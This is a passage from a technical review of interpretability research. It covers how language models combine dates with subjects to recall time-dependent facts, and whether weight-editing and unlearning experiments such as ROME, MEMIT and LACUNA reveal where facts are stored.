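Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for components that matter only for dated facts. They built circuits, as Yao and colleagues had done for commonsense relations, but scored each connection by its effect on the object that was correct in a given year. They studied Llama-2-7b-chat, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and Phi-3-mini. The dated circuits covered athletes' teams, presidents, company CEOs and defense budgets in 1999, 2004 and 2009. The undated ones covered four relations, including the color inside a fruit and the value of a Roman numeral.

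A few attention heads, which Park and colleagues call temporal heads, appeared in almost all the dated circuits and in none of the undated ones. They are in layers 15 and 18 of Llama 2, layer 17 of Qwen1.5 and layer 10 of Phi-3. All three models have 32 layers. They attend strongly to the date and the words of the subject.

Most MLP modules in the circuits appeared for both dated and undated facts, but they may still use the date. These circuits, like those from Yao and colleagues, contain far fewer MLP modules than attention heads, so a search for components that work only on dated facts was much more likely to find heads.

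Park and colleagues tested the heads by setting the heads' outputs to zero. The table gives the average probability of the correct object before and after, and the F1 score on TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions.

| Model | Dated facts | Undated facts | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5 | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% | 49.7 → 49.5 |
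| Phi-3-mini | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% | 46.8 → 46.2 |

The damage is specific to dated facts, but it is modest and very uneven. Llama 2 keeps 86% of its average probability, and about half of the drop comes from questions about the most popular film in a given country and year. In Phi-3, nearly all of the drop comes from defense budgets, where the probability falls from 73.7% to 11.5%. The average for the other six categories falls by only 0.7 points. In some categories, the probability was also too low to fall much. A random choice among eleven yearly GDP figures would be right about 9% of the time, and Llama 2 started at 10.4%.

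These results show that the heads contribute to some dated facts, but much of the information about the date probably reaches the answer in other ways. The opposite experiment, adding a head's output, also supports the heads' role in two of the models. In Llama 2, adding the layer 18 head's output from other prompts about 2009 changed the answer about Russia's president that year from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev. The method worked most often with this head in Llama 2 and with the temporal head in Qwen1.5. The method had little effect in Phi-3.

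The heads don't seem to respond to numbers in general, since they were absent from the circuits for Roman numerals and for the number of sides of a shape. They did appear, with lower scores, when the prompt had "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens" instead of "In 2004". A useful further control would be a dated prompt whose answer doesn't change, such as "In 2004, the capital of France was". If the heads mattered there too, they would be carrying the date even when the answer doesn't depend on it.

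Park and colleagues also traced Llama 2 on prompts such as "In 1999, Lionel Messi was a member of sports team". They traced the subject, the relation and the object separately, using a placeholder for the object. Restoring the states of the subject and the year together, at around layers 10 to 20, had the strongest effect, and the effects for the relation and object were weaker. They conclude that the model treats a subject in a given year as a distinct entity.

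The traces are too limited to establish this. They are examples for two years, not averages over many facts, and restoring the subject and year together can't show whether the year acts through the subject. Some traces also measure the probability of "New", which is the first token of Newell's Old Boys but could also begin the names of many other teams.

### Noise on the name and noise on the date

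Huang and colleagues separated the two influences by adding noise to either the subject or the date. They used 500 pairs of dated facts that LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct answered correctly, drawn from changes recorded in Wikidata since the start of 2023. One record in their dataset concerns Toronto, where Olivia Chow succeeded John Tory as mayor. The table shows where restoring each component's output had the largest effect on the probability of the correct answer:

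| Noise on | MLP outputs | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | Last subject token, layers 4–8 (0.549 at layer 4) | Last prompt token, layer 16 |
| The date | Last prompt token, a mild peak | Last prompt token, layers 10–15 (0.356 at layer 10) |

When noise is added to the subject, the trace of a dated fact looks like that of an undated one. GPT-J is the best comparison because Meng and colleagues traced undated facts there and placed recall in layers 3 to 8. Huang and colleagues report that the MLP effects for dated facts peak in the same range, so the date doesn't seem to move the early site.

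The height of the peak is harder to interpret. At 0.549, it is about eight times the MLP peak of 0.066 that Meng and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL. But only 533 of the 22,708 records, about 2%, met the condition for tracing, and LLaMA-3 may be unusually confident about these facts. If so, noise could lower the probability of the answer by a larger amount.

When Huang and colleagues added noise to the date, restoring MLP outputs at the subject had a negligible effect. They conclude that the model retrieves the subject without regard to time and that later layers apply the date. To support this, they compared the states at the last subject token between a prompt with an old date and one with a new date. In layers 4 to 8, the cosine similarity was at least 0.97, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

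That similarity leaves more room for the date than it seems to. For two vectors of equal length, the distance between them as a share of that length is

$$\sqrt{2(1-\cos\theta)}$$

At a cosine of 0.97, the two states can differ by about a quarter of their length (0.24), which could be enough to distinguish two mayors or two clubs. Comparing the states of different people in the same year would show whether 0.97 is unusually high for this model.

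At the last token of the prompt, the similarity between the states rose to about 0.82 in the middle layers and fell to about 0.70 in the upper ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that incoming information about the subject makes the states more alike, and that the date then makes them less alike. The fall would probably occur under any explanation, since the model is producing two different answers.

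They also blocked attention from the last token to the date, though only in a model they had already edited to give different answers for different dates. Blocking layers 2 to 8 lowered the share of facts with both answers correct from 74% to 23%. Blocking layers 9 to 15, where the trace peaks, made no difference. The last token may already have enough information about the date by layer 9. That would explain why restoring attention at layer 10 helps a damaged run, while blocking it doesn't hurt a normal run.

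Accuracy on undated prompts stayed at 76% throughout, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the intervention is selective. But those prompts contain no date, so there was no attention to block.

### Two routes from the year to the answer

In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui swapped one year for another instead of adding noise. They used prompts of the form "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", preceded by five completed examples. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and a DeepSeek model distilled onto Llama. They kept only facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, and only if the model answered correctly for at least two years with different answers.

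They first blocked attention to the year over nine layers at a time. The right answer became less likely when they blocked the subject's attention to the year in the lower and middle layers, or the last token's attention to it from the middle layers onward. Blocking the relation words' attention to the year had much less effect. They call the path from the year through the subject the subject-mediated route, and the path from the year straight to the last token the direct route.

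To test the subject-mediated route, they swapped the state at the last subject token between years. For example, they ran the 2010 prompt with the state at "Ronaldo" from the 2020 prompt. These swaps made the object for the new year more likely and the object for the old year less likely. If a subject had other objects in other years, their logits hardly changed. The effect was strongest in the middle layers.

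Niwa and colleagues found strong evidence that the models combine the year with the particular subject before the end of the prompt, rather than adding the same "2020" signal to every subject. They calculated the average difference between the states for two years across other subjects and added it to the original state. With attention to the year blocked elsewhere, this recovered at most 10% of the logit difference between the two answers, while the true state for the new year recovered 24% to 38%.

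Attention must then read the subject's state, and the relation largely determines which heads do so. Niwa and colleagues selected the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject changed most with the relation relative to the year. Removing what these heads read from the subject changed the model's top prediction in 52% to 67% of prompts, compared with 8% to 12% for similar random heads. The figure was only 2% to 5% for heads selected because their attention changed more with the year. The year therefore seems to affect what heads read from the subject more than which heads read it. Temporal heads could still matter by reading from the date itself.

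For the direct route, Niwa and colleagues changed only what the last token receives from the year. They calculated how the year's attention contribution differs between the two prompts, then added that difference in every layer of the run with the other year.

The MLP modules at the last token recovered 0.37 to 0.49 of the logit difference between the two answers. When Niwa and colleagues held these modules' outputs at their old values, the remaining recovery was at most 0.01. The modules' own contributions began to favor the right object only in the upper layers.

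The MLP modules are clearly necessary here, and the word order helps explain why. The year comes before the name, so the states at "2020" contain nothing about Ronaldo. The signal from the year can't favor Juventus until the model combines it with information about Ronaldo. The experiment doesn't show whether the upper MLP modules retrieve the club or select one that attention has already brought from the name.

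The two routes also work largely in parallel. When only one was available, each still favored the right object, and their separate effects added up to within 7% of their joint effect in every model. Together they accounted for 69% to 90% of the year's full effect. Most facts use both routes, but the balance depends on the relation:

| Measure | Political or other position | Sports team |
|---|---|---|
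| Subject-mediated share of the two routes' effects | 64–75% | 20–46% |
| Recovery of the right object's logit from replacing the subject's state | 0.59–0.77 | 0.29–0.50 |
| Recovery through MLP modules at the last token | 0.16–0.23 | 0.43–0.68 |

All three measures agree, and the ranges cover all four models. This is better evidence than the undated traces that the relations differ, because the models, format and interventions are the same. The subjects still differ, since one relation is mostly about officeholders and the other is about athletes.

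### Does the year change the subject's state?

All three studies find that the subject still matters when a fact has a date, but only Huang and colleagues show that lower-layer MLP modules carry the effect at the subject. Like them, Niwa and colleagues find that the date acts at the last token. The studies disagree mainly about whether the subject's state depends on the date. Huang and colleagues consider it almost independent of the date, while the other two groups consider it specific to the date.

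The position of the date is an unlikely explanation. Park et al. and Niwa et al. both put the year first, and Huang et al. must have done so in at least some prompts, because otherwise the states at the subject would be identical and their similarity would be exactly 1. Differences between the models are also an unlikely explanation, because LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct is closely related to Llama-3.1-8B, and Niwa et al. found the subject-mediated route in all four of their models.

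The choice of relations doesn't offer an easy answer either. Positions held make up 24% of Huang and colleagues' dataset, and Niwa and colleagues found the subject-mediated route strongest for this relation. But the small subset that Huang and colleagues traced could have a different mix of relations.

The difference more likely comes from what each study measured. Huang and colleagues based their conclusion on MLP outputs and state similarity in layers 4 to 8, while Niwa and colleagues replaced whole states and found the largest effects in the middle layers. Both results could be right if the lower MLP modules retrieve much the same information about Ronaldo in any year and higher layers then adjust it to the date. Swapping the year and restoring MLP and attention outputs separately at the subject would show which component makes that adjustment.

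A similar difference in method could explain why the MLP effect at the last token is mild in one study and decisive in the other. Huang and colleagues describe restoring one component at a time, which would have little effect if many upper layers each contribute a small part. Niwa and colleagues froze all the MLP modules at that token together. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) also supports a role for MLP modules. It studied small models with transcoders, which approximate MLP modules using features that are easier to interpret. Removing features shared by many dates made the models lose track of the date. Removing random features lowered their F1 score but left their use of dates intact.

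A date can also have an early site when the prompt has no other subject. A model should continue "In 1960 there" with "was", but use "is" or "will" if the year is in the future. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* found that a single direction at the last token of the year controls this choice in layers 4 to 22 of OLMo2-7B. Blocking attention and MLP modules confirmed that these layers matter. The early site at the date was weak in the traces by Huang and colleagues, which would make sense if the model can't use the date until it has identified whose club or office the prompt concerns.

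The subject-mediated route is impossible if the date comes after the name, as in "Cristiano Ronaldo, in 2020, played for", so the model would have to combine the two at the date or later. Niwa and colleagues did not test this order because such sentences are unusual in English, so a change in the routes could result from the odd wording. They suggest using a language in which both orders are natural.

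## Does a successful edit confirm where knowledge is stored?

Causal tracing doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't show directly where the model stores a fact. Meng and colleagues therefore also rewrote the weights of one MLP layer in the traced region and checked whether GPT-2 XL then gave a new answer. The edits worked, and later studies of commonsense and grammar used the same editing methods.

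A successful edit to a layer shows that changing that layer can control the model's answer. It is weak evidence that the model stored the original fact there, because edits also work at layers where tracing shows little effect. Failed edits and attempts to erase a fact permanently can be more informative.

### How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats the second matrix of an MLP module, *B*, as a memory that returns a value for each key. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

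1. **Find the key.** The model reads "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts. The average of the module's intermediate values at the last token of the name is the key *k*\*.
2. **Find the value.** An optimizer searches for a vector *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the module's output at that token. A second term keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were.
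3. **Change the matrix.** The update makes *B* return *v*\* for *k*\* while disturbing its other outputs as little as possible:

$$\hat{B} = B + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Bk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

*C* summarizes how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. For any other key *k*, the module's output changes by

$$\hat{B}k - Bk = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Bk_*)$$

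The fraction is 1 for the Space Needle's own key and close to 0 for an unrelated key, so most other subjects keep their properties.

MEMIT extends the method to many facts and several layers. In GPT-J, Meng and colleagues chose layers 3 to 8, where the severed traces had shown the largest role for MLP modules. For each fact, they first find the hidden state *z* that would produce the new answer if it replaced the state *h* at layer 8. They then edit the layers from the lowest to the highest. With *L* = 8, the edit at layer *l* aims to add

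$$r^{(l)} = \frac{z - h^{(L)}}{L - l + 1}$$

MEMIT spreads each change to GPT-J across layers 3 to 8. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the activations after editing each layer, since a change in one layer affects those above it. After 10,000 edits, MEMIT gave the intended answer for 96.7% of the edited prompts, compared with 21.0% for ROME applied one fact at a time.

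### From a successful edit to a storage site

The argument from editing to storage has four premises:

1. Tracing shows that the answer depends on MLP modules in certain layers at the subject's last token.
2. If the weights of those modules store the fact, rewriting them should change the answer.
3. Rewriting them does change the answer, including for paraphrases, and mostly leaves other subjects alone.
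4. Rewriting weights elsewhere would not work as well.

The conclusion is that those weights store the fact. The fourth premise often goes unstated, but the argument needs it. How much a success should change our minds depends on how likely the edit was to succeed anyway:

$$\frac{P(\text{here}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{elsewhere}\mid\text{success})} = \frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{here})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{elsewhere})}\times\frac{P(\text{here})}{P(\text{elsewhere})}$$

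If edits succeed 99% of the time where the model stores the fact and 96% of the time elsewhere, a successful edit multiplies the odds that the fact is stored at the edited location by only 1.03.

ROME's formula gives a reason to doubt the fourth premise. The formula replaces whatever the module returns for the Space Needle with *v*\*, a vector optimized to produce "Paris", whether or not the module had stored "Seattle". The edit should therefore work at any layer where a new vector at the subject's last token can still affect the answer.

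### Tracing effects and edit success in GPT-J

Hase and colleagues tested the fourth premise on the 652 CounterFact facts they had traced in GPT-J. They edited each fact at nine different layers, from layer 1 to layer 28, and measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability each edit achieved:

$$\frac{P_{\mathrm{edited}}(o_{\mathrm{new}}) - P(o_{\mathrm{new}})}{1 - P(o_{\mathrm{new}})}$$

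ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. The lower score at the last layer isn't evidence of where knowledge is stored, because a value written at the subject in that layer can't reach a later token.

They then asked whether an edit works better at layers where the same fact has a strong tracing effect. At layer 6, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. They also used regressions to predict the score from the choice of layer, with and without the tracing effect. The table gives the share of the variation between edits that each regression explained:

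| Editing method and test | Layer alone | Layer and tracing effect |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, edited prompt | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Fine-tuning one layer, edited prompt | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| MEMIT, edited prompt | 67.7% | 67.8% |
| ROME, paraphrases | 27.9% | 30.3% |

The first row is weak evidence. If ROME scores above 96% almost everywhere, most of the variation probably comes from its failure at the last layer, leaving little else for tracing to explain. The other rows are better evidence because they leave more variation unexplained, and tracing still explains very little of it. Noise in single traces would weaken any correlation but is unlikely to turn a strong positive relation into a slightly negative one across 652 facts. The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second collection of facts, and when facts were located by zeroing MLP outputs instead of adding noise.

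Inserting a false answer may be the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, so Hase and colleagues built four variants of the editing problem. The table describes each variant using the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The last column gives the largest increase in explained variation from adding tracing results, across four editing methods (ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one or five layers).

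| Problem | Goal of the edit | Added by tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original problem) | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make the answer the model gives after noise more likely | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more likely despite noise on the name | 3.2 points |

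Fact forcing is the editing task most similar to causal tracing, since both try to recover the right answer from a corrupted name. It shows the clearest positive relation between tracing results and edit success, but even there the choice of layer matters far more to edit success. The relation is less clear for erasure, which is more surprising because knowing where a model stores a fact should help remove it.

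These regressions compare facts with one another, and they show that a fact whose trace peaks at layer 17 is not noticeably easier to edit at that layer than one whose trace peaks at layer 6. Early-to-middle layers may still be good places to edit on average, and Hase and colleagues recommend always editing there. Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact predicts that the choice among those layers should matter little, but not that edits at layers 1 and 25 would work almost as well.

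### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

A hidden state is a sum of contributions, so a later layer can outweigh an earlier one. Suppose MLP modules in layers 5 to 9 add a vector that raises the logit of "Seattle" by 6. An edit at layer 15 that raises the logit of "Paris" by 10 would change the answer, even though the original contribution is still in the sum.

An edit to a layer before those that store a fact can succeed by changing the input to later layers. For example, a new vector at layer 3 could make the state at "Space Needle" resemble that of a landmark in Paris. The unedited modules in layers 5 to 9 would then retrieve "Paris".

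Hase and colleagues propose that overriding explains their results, which they summarize as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this surprising because arbitrarily swapping layers badly damages a transformer, so the depth at which information enters should matter. But Meng and colleagues based their conjecture on evidence that layers can be swapped with little effect. The two views are compatible if only nearby layers are interchangeable. ROME also has an advantage over a swapped layer because its optimizer fits the new vector to the layers that will process it.

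*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows how a poorly optimized edit can make a location look special. Wang and Veitch used a probe to select the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose outputs best distinguished true from false answers. Adding a simple "truthful" direction to those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

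But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, the random heads worked about as well as the selected ones, and both nearly matched training that was not restricted to particular heads. They also trained edits for 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five were equally effective. Truthfulness is a broad tendency, and these edits changed attention heads, so the result may not apply to single facts in MLP modules. It still shows that an editing study needs control locations and should find the best edit for each location.

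### Different questions about location

Hase and colleagues argue that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact, while editing shows where a change in the weights best controls the answer. If they're right, the lack of correlation between the two is no reason to reject the early site, but a successful edit also can't be cited to confirm a trace.

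Editing results may still give some support to what the traces suggest about token position, since ROME works better on average at the last subject token than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues caution that nobody had tested this for individual facts.

A survey preprint from August 2026, which is not peer reviewed, similarly separates three claims: a few units contain readable information about a fact, intervening on a few units changes the answer, and updating a few weights can change the knowledge. It found direct comparisons mainly between the second and third, and no study that had rigorously measured all three together.

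Some recent methods choose where to edit without relying on a fixed storage site. *Fisher-Driven Adaptive Locating for Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) selects layers separately for each update by measuring how sensitive the model's predictions are to its weights, and reports more effective edits. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, reverse the direction of tracing by comparing successful and failed edits to find which computations change when an edit works.

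### Edits of commonsense and grammar

The commonsense edits lack the control that the fourth premise requires. Gupta and colleagues repaired many plausibility judgments by editing MLP layers, but MEMIT can probably change a True or False label by editing any of many layers, including ones that play no special role in the judgment. The edits would support a particular location only if they worked better there than at other layers and tokens, with the method tuned separately for each.

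The same applies to grammar. Niu and colleagues used an MLP edit to change "are" to "is" after a particular subject, which shows that such an edit can control a verb form but not that the edited layer normally determines agreement. ROME would probably succeed even if the model computed the verb form entirely at the end of the prompt, because attention can carry the new vector there.

### When a failed edit counts against a location

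An edit's failure to carry over can still be evidence about where a fact is stored. If an edit replaced the only stored copy of a fact, every computation that uses that copy should reflect the change. The edits that carried over to the first step of two-step questions but not the second count against the view that the edited layers supply the fact in both steps, though shortcuts could explain part of the failure.

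A test is useful here only if the storage hypothesis predicts that the edited model should pass it. This is true of paraphrases that keep the subject's name, but not of reversed prompts such as the one about Rome and Italy.

An edit can also fail because of the editing method. ROME optimizes *v*\* for one wording of the prompt, preceded by random text, so the new value may fit that wording too closely even when the edit is in the right layer. Tracing added only 2.4 points to the explained variation in ROME's paraphrase scores, so poor generalization doesn't reliably indicate that an edit missed the traced site.

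### Changing an answer and erasing a fact

Research on unlearning, which aims to remove information from a trained model, reaches similar conclusions. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, describes controlled experiments in which updating random regions of a model worked as well as updating the regions a localization method had chosen. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) accordingly treats localization as one input in choosing which weights to update.

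But most such comparisons judge success by the model's output, so they can't distinguish a fact that has been removed from one that the model still stores but no longer outputs. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) addressed this by choosing in advance where a model would store information. They trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and let the text about each group update only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights.

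They then applied three existing unlearning methods, including AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME and MEMIT, and checked whether the changes fell on the weights that stored the information. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen storage weight stands out more than a randomly chosen other weight, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored only 0.515, yet it suppressed the addresses almost as well as a method that was given the correct weights, which scored 0.915. This is strong evidence that changing a model's answers doesn't require finding where the information is stored.

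Location did seem to affect whether the information stayed gone. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models to answer questions about other people, then asked up to 200 times for the supposedly forgotten details. The method that used the known weights leaked the fewest email addresses, but for phone and driver's license numbers it was no more resistant than the best existing method.

The comparison can't separate the effect of location from that of method, because the informed method also used a different training objective. Applying that objective to an equally large random set of weights would isolate the effect of location. The storage is also artificial, since the chosen weights are scattered over most of the network and ordinary training might spread a fact much more widely.

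Researchers could still adapt the resurfacing test to the original facts. They could use ROME to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, editing one copy at a layer with a strong tracing effect and another at a layer with a weak one, and then fine-tune both copies on unrelated facts. If "Seattle" returned more often in the copy edited at the layer with the weak effect, that would be better evidence that the fact is stored where tracing locates it than the success of either edit.
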